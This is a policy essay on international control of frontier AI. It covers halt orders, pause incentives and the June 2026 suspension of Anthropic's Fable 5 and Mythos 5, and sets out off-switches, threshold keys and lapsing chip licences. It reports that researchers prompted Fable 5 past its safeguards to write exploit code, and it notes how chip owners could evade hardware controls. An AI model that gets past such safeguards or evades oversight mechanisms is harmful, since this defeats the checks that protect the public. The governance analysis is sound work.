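Both governments had understandable reasons not to go first. If the United States had destroyed its bombs, it would have depended on a Soviet promise that nobody could check. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and submit its atomic research to control, then trust the United States to disarm later, in an organisation where American allies had most of the votes. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members approved the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan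 went no further in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

An AI agency would face the same dispute over vetoes as the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, because the United States and China are unlikely to join a body that can overrule them. One compromise is to let a member veto a new limit but not a finding that it has broken a limit it already accepted. However, the Baruch Plan also sought to remove the veto only for violations, and the Soviet Union still refused. A state that distrusts those who judge violations may object to this compromise as strongly as to losing its veto entirely.

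Agreeing on how much each country should give up is just as difficult, because negotiators could call very different rules equal treatment. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If both cut their capacity by half, the United States would keep its five-to-one lead, and China would have reason to complain. If both accepted a ceiling at China's present level, the United States would have to idle four-fifths of its capacity.

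### Orders against a leader, and members that leave

Rivals may also use the power to intervene against whichever developer is ahead. Suppose a developer has a three-month lead and the others vote to halt only its model for 60 days. If they keep working, it loses about two-thirds of its lead, even if a later review clears the model. Recusing the target would still leave its rivals voting, so the body could leave the decision to independent members. It could also apply the same test to every comparable model, so that a company voting for a strict standard would have to meet it too.

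Other members may comply until an order becomes too burdensome and then leave. In the game, this is most likely when an outsider is catching up, because the same pause then brings less benefit. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June offer to slow down if its rivals did "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. Anthropic's November delay did not depend on rivals, but the company alone decides when it has done enough to resume.

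A body that nobody can leave would attract few members. A body that allows withdrawal could require a notice period longer than the longest halt it can order, so that a member could not escape an order by resigning. Each developer could also deposit money when it joins and lose the money if it violated an order. This would make a large penalty easier to collect, although a company might still give up its deposit for a valuable enough lead over its competitors.

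### The political positions in 2026

The US administration has rejected a general slowdown. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump called such efforts a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He also called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

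The US administration has taken some precautions. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release, but rules out compulsory licences. By the end of September, the administration had agreed to an incident channel with China and obtained voluntary promises from six companies. Other American politicians want much more. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes new legislation more likely, but the president could veto it.

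Chinese officials and state media objected to who would write the rules and to their purpose. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said fearmongering and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance of AI. The Global Times, also a state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook.

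Beijing's suspicion of Amodei's AI slowdown plan has some basis. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote that the democracies' main task was to "avoid squandering our advantage". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the company wants to slow the race while its own country is ahead. But Amodei also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, so his plan does not exclude China permanently.

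The United States and China agree on avoiding new regulators. In early September, every G20 member backed American-sponsored principles that favour existing regulators and rules against demonstrated harms. TechRepublic reads China's support as tactical, since both countries benefit from light rules. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission pointed to the dangers that rogue models had exposed and said agreement among so many countries was not easy. The principles will make a new AI agency harder to propose, especially one meant to act before anyone is hurt, though they don't forbid one.

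The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that neither the United States nor China joined the September Call for new international controls. Each is building its own group. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, has 24 signatories.

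Even so, both governments would suffer if either country's developers lost control of a powerful model, because its agents could attack systems anywhere. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks, and the need for international coordination, more concretely. It also found that the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions founded in February 2025, mainly represents China abroad and did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. The paper is good evidence that influential people in China take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that the government would accept a limit. A shared fear of disaster gives both powers a reason to prefer a joint pause to an open race, but as the game shows, each may still prefer to continue while the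 other waits.

### What could keep members in

Benefits can partly replace penalties. If each developer that paused received something worth an extra 1, the two thresholds in the original game would fall from 2 and 3 to 1 and 2. A consortium could offer joint safety research or warnings about attacks, which help members without closing the gap between them. States without frontier developers might want computing capacity, training or guaranteed access to models. At the July conference, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for guaranteed access for developing countries. Companies and states with these resources would need to promise to provide them for years, because a benefit that one government can withdraw gives that government power over all the others.

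Access to a large market is a strong incentive for a developer that needs foreign customers, but a weak one if its home market is large enough. Access to advanced chips gives more leverage. In US Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to these chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could help China close the gap.

A government cannot use the same chips both to keep China behind and to reward it for joining. If the United States sold China more chips in return for inspections, it would give up part of its lead before knowing whether the inspections worked. If it refused to sell any, China would have little to lose by staying out. The United States could start by selling a small quantity for monitored data centres and sell more after each successful inspection, although chips already delivered would be hard to recover.

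Splitting a long pause into short ones can also make cooperation possible without a formal penalty. Suppose the two developers repeat the original game, and both continue development forever once either has cheated. A developer that cheats gains 2 in the first round and loses 4 in every later one. Pausing is then worthwhile if each developer values the next round at least one-third as much as the present one. If an outsider has cut the value of a joint pause to 6, they must value it at least two-thirds as much. This works only if members detect cheating before the next round, and if no developer can win the race outright by cheating in a single round. Short pauses with frequent checks are therefore easier to sustain than one long pause.

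AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. The United States could test its inspectors and rules on its own developers before asking China to trust them. American developers would lose some of their lead over China in the meantime. Amodei estimates that lead at six to twelve months at most, so the United States could pause alone for a few weeks and stay ahead, but probably not for a year.

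Verification supports all of these remedies, because members cannot reward compliance or punish cheating that they cannot see. It should cover the work that continues during a pause. UA.News reports that Anthropic kept doing smaller-scale research while it delayed its main training run, and that Amodei expects this to recover some of the lost time. An agreement that covered only large training runs would allow such research, and rivals might call it cheating. Members should therefore agree in advance which research may continue, and let evaluators see enough of a developer's computing records to tell whether the developer has kept within those limits.

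## Carrying out an order

If a body votes to halt a frontier model and the developer is willing to obey, the developer's staff still have to find and stop every running copy, let outsiders confirm that the model has stopped, and help the customers who relied on it. If the developer refuses, the body needs another company or a government that can cut off the model's computing power.

### From the vote to the switch

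The body should send its notice to a named officer at the developer who can act without asking the chief executive, or to a named deputy on nights and holidays. A digital signature would let the officer rule out a forgery. The notice should identify the model by its weights, because one model can have several product names. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic withdrew in June 2026, were the same underlying model with different safeguards, so an order against only one product would have left the model running in the other. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to check for aliases and fallback settings that still pointed to either product.

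If AI agents are attacking someone, staff should first cut the agents' internet access and cancel their passwords. They should copy the logs before shutting down the machines, because investigators will need them. A full halt also covers use by the developer's own staff, training runs that build on the model, and copies on other companies' clouds. This is where the order depends most on the developer's cooperation, since probably nobody else knows where all the copies are.

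Anyone can send a request to a public service to check that it has stopped, but internal use is harder to check. An embedded evaluator could compare the weights on the developer's servers with those identified in the notice, but only on servers the evaluator knows about. Cloud bills and electricity records might reveal other servers.

Customers need a substitute when a model is halted. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, but Greenberg Traurig warned companies to check that a replacement complied with their contracts and any industry rules. A customer can hardly do that in one evening. The body could require developers to name and test a substitute for each model in advance, and let hospitals or power companies apply for limited access during a halt.

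### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyberdefence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the US government.

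At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to have a licence to export either model or provide it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the requirement would last until the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), revised or cancelled it in another letter, and that Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

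The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone within hours. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it disagreed with the decision but would comply.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to restrict every foreigner.

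It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model's technology. BIS itself had advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the legal basis plausible, but strongest for the weights. On 23 June, after the models had been offline for 11 days, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

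The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. The company later reported that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the code that exploited one of them. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they make it fair to ask why the government restricted only Anthropic's models.

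Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, put that question to Lutnick on 18 June in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem and what would end the restriction. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the directive and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk.

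Lutnick ended the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, he allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and let Anthropic's foreign employees work with it again. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

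Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned to users on 1 July.

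A collective body could make the same mistake with the scope of an order. Before excluding only some users, it should check that the developer can identify them. An order limited to one region would be easier to follow than one based on nationality, because developers can use billing addresses and network locations. The order should also say who may keep working on the model. The June directive barred foreign employees, which risked excluding people Anthropic needed to fix the model. The staged return is worth copying because it gave defenders access while the public version was still under review.

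The speed of the June directive is a poor guide to how fast a collective body could act. One official signed it, and American courts and prosecutors had jurisdiction over the company. A body of several states would first have to vote. It would then have to rely on the developer's home government to carry out its order, unless national law already made such orders binding.

### Where outsiders can act

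If a developer refuses to stop a model, outsiders can try to act through the developer's suppliers. The times in the table are rough estimates that apply only if someone has the legal power to give the instruction.

| Point of control | Time to take effect | Reach | Side effects | Developer's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | Minutes to hours | Everyone who uses the hosted model | Customers lose the model | Needed |
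| Cloud provider | Hours | Copies and computing power on that cloud | May stop the developer's other products | Not needed, unless the developer owns the cloud |
| Data centre | Hours to days | Everything in the building, including training and internal use | Stops other customers' work and may destroy evidence | Not needed if someone else runs the building |
| Chip supply | Months to years | Future computing capacity | Raises costs for other buyers and encourages rival chipmakers | Not needed |
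| Custody of weights | The next time the model starts | Copies that need the custodian's key | A lost key could make the model unusable | Needed to set it up |

Cloud providers are the quickest way to carry out an order without the developer's help. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable 5 through their own platforms and could have removed it. Stopping a training run on rented chips is less precise, because the provider may not know which model a customer is running and might have to suspend the whole account. The provider may also have a stake in the outcome. Amazon, whose researchers found the flaw in Fable 5, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Google could not act as an outside check on its own models.

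Anyone who controls a data centre's power supply can stop whatever is running there. This is one of the few ways to end internal use against a developer's will, but a developer with several data centres could resume the work elsewhere from a saved copy.

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has claimed some control over foreign data centres through a rule on the American chips they use. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chips already installed can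 also need a new authorisation if the data centre starts serving such a customer.

This lets the United States restrict the use of data centres abroad without owning them. But the rule applies to customers, not particular models, and depends on operators finding out who ultimately owns each customer. Its legal basis may also be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules.

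Cutting off new chips is far too slow for an emergency, because chips already delivered keep working. It is better suited to enforcing a long-term limit on a whole industry than an order against one model.

An outside custodian could hold the key to a model's encrypted weights and refuse to release it during a halt. That would prevent the model from starting again, but would not stop a copy already running. It would also be useless if the developer had kept an unencrypted copy.

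### Splitting a key among the members

Members of a collective body are unlikely to trust one another with the only key. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method, known as threshold secret sharing, for dividing a secret such as a key among *n* holders. Any *k* of them can rebuild the secret, but any smaller group learns nothing about it.

For a toy example with *k* = 3, let the secret be 7 and hide it in the formula

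f(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

The first holder gets f(1) = 10, the second f(2) = 15 and the third f(3) = 22. Only one curve of this type passes through all three points, and its value at x = 0 is the secret. The holders can calculate it directly:

3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7

Two holders cannot do this, because many such curves pass through two points. With only the shares 10 and 15, the formula could also be 9 − x + 2x², which would make the secret 9. In this toy version, two holders who knew that the formula used whole numbers could still work out that the secret was odd. Real systems prevent this by calculating with remainders after division by a large prime. The organiser can create more shares from the same formula, such as f(4) = 31, and any three will still be enough.

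Once three holders have rebuilt a key in one place, someone there could copy it and use it later without them. Threshold signatures are safer for a power that members use repeatedly. Each member signs an instruction with its own share of the key, and once *k* members have signed, their signatures combine into a valid one without anyone assembling the full key.

### A licence that lapses

The members could use these signatures to license AI chips for a limited time. A chip would run normally until its licence expired, then stop or slow down unless at least *k* of the *n* members had signed a new one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that such licences could require signatures from all or a majority of a group of governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which several parties must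 sign before a frontier training run can begin.

Requiring more signatures for renewal lets fewer members order a halt. If renewal needs *k* of *n* signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 members can stop the chips by refusing to sign. Under a four-of-five rule, two members can halt everything. A five-member body that wants a halt to need three votes should require three signatures for renewal.

A member may also fail to sign because of a power cut, a cyberattack or a political crisis at home. Suppose the members renew the licence every week, and each independently has a 5% chance of missing the deadline by accident.

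| Signatures needed, out of five | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance of at least one accidental stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | More than 99.9% |
| 4 | 2 | About 70% |
| 3 | 3 | About 6% |
| 2 | 4 | About 0.2% |

With longer licences, fewer would lapse by accident, but a halt would take longer. If members decide not to renew a 30-day licence the day after it is issued, the chips can still run for another 29 days, which is longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted. A body could require renewal every few days, with a short grace period for members that miss the deadline by accident, but an attacker could use the grace period too.

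A lapsed licence stops everything on the chip, including safe models and unrelated research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a budget of calculations instead of an expiry date, so heavy training would run out sooner than light use. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that later versions could permit only approved weights or tasks. That would work much better for an order against one model, but the chip would need a way to identify what it was running.

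### How mature is the technology?

Parts of a system for enforcing orders through AI chips already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, and compares it to a commercial Intel product that unlocks chip features under licence. But *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that most proposals for enforcing rules on AI chips are still policy ideas rather than designs engineers could build. It favours a chip that can slow AI work by degrees, which would give officials an option between full speed and a complete stop.

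*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each able to disable an essential circuit. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but a fault in one could stop a lawful user's chip. Designing and manufacturing new hardware takes years, and replacing older chips takes longer.

The owner of a chip may have months to examine and alter it in private, so a government determined to escape the controls would be much harder to stop than an ordinary company. Buyers worry that the maker or a foreign government has hidden another way to spy on the chip or switch it off. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore requires that third parties be able to check the system, and that nobody change its rules unless enough of the parties named in advance approve. Members would also have to trust the factory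 and the people who install the keys.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that older chips would remain outside the system for a long time, but argues that controlling new ones would still be effective because their share would grow. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year, every new chip had the controls, and no old chips were retired, the controls would cover 87.5% of capacity after three years. But the remaining 12.5% would equal the world's entire starting capacity, which would be enough to train models like those of that time.

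American lawmakers have so far concentrated on finding chips. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify their location, through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. It would not let anyone disable a smuggled chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Representative Bill Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, under which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before connecting. That would give one government control over whether the chips could be used, and other countries would have good reason to want a share of that control before buying them.

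The industry disagrees about whether even tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's requirements "potentially infeasible", while Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this. But it now plans to require some overseas cloud companies to use its own location tool, which already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

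### What an order cannot undo

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an order can only make the model harder to get and run. Download sites can remove it and large cloud companies can refuse to host it, which would stop many casual users because the biggest models need expensive chips. Anyone who already has a copy and enough chips can keep running the model and can train its safeguards out.

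Knowledge can also spread without the weights. Researchers change jobs and publish methods, and a competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. A halt on public release would stop a competitor from collecting new answers, but would not recover those it had already collected.

Members also cannot directly stop a model outside their territory. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that restricting chip sales moves development elsewhere, and notes that the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei within a year of tighter American controls. This shows that chip controls do not stop a determined state, but it leaves open how much they delay one, and a delay may be enough for a temporary halt.

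The value of a halt therefore depends partly on how soon someone else can offer the same ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weights models were on average about three months behind the best models overall. If that gap still held, a 60-day halt on a model with a dangerous new ability could end before any open-weights model caught up. During a six-month halt, people could get a similar ability elsewhere for about the last three months.

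The average is a rough guide, because the gap differs between abilities and may have changed since 2025. There seems to have been no gap for the flaws in Amazon's report, since the models that reproduced Fable 5's results in Anthropic's tests included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weights models.

Before ordering a halt, the body should test the best open-weights models for the ability that worries it, and repeat the test before each renewal. If one of them already has the ability, halting another model will protect few people, and the body would do better to warn operators of vulnerable systems. If none does, operators may have a few months to repair their systems. The halted model could help them find the flaws, so the body has good reason to let a small group of defenders keep using it under supervision.
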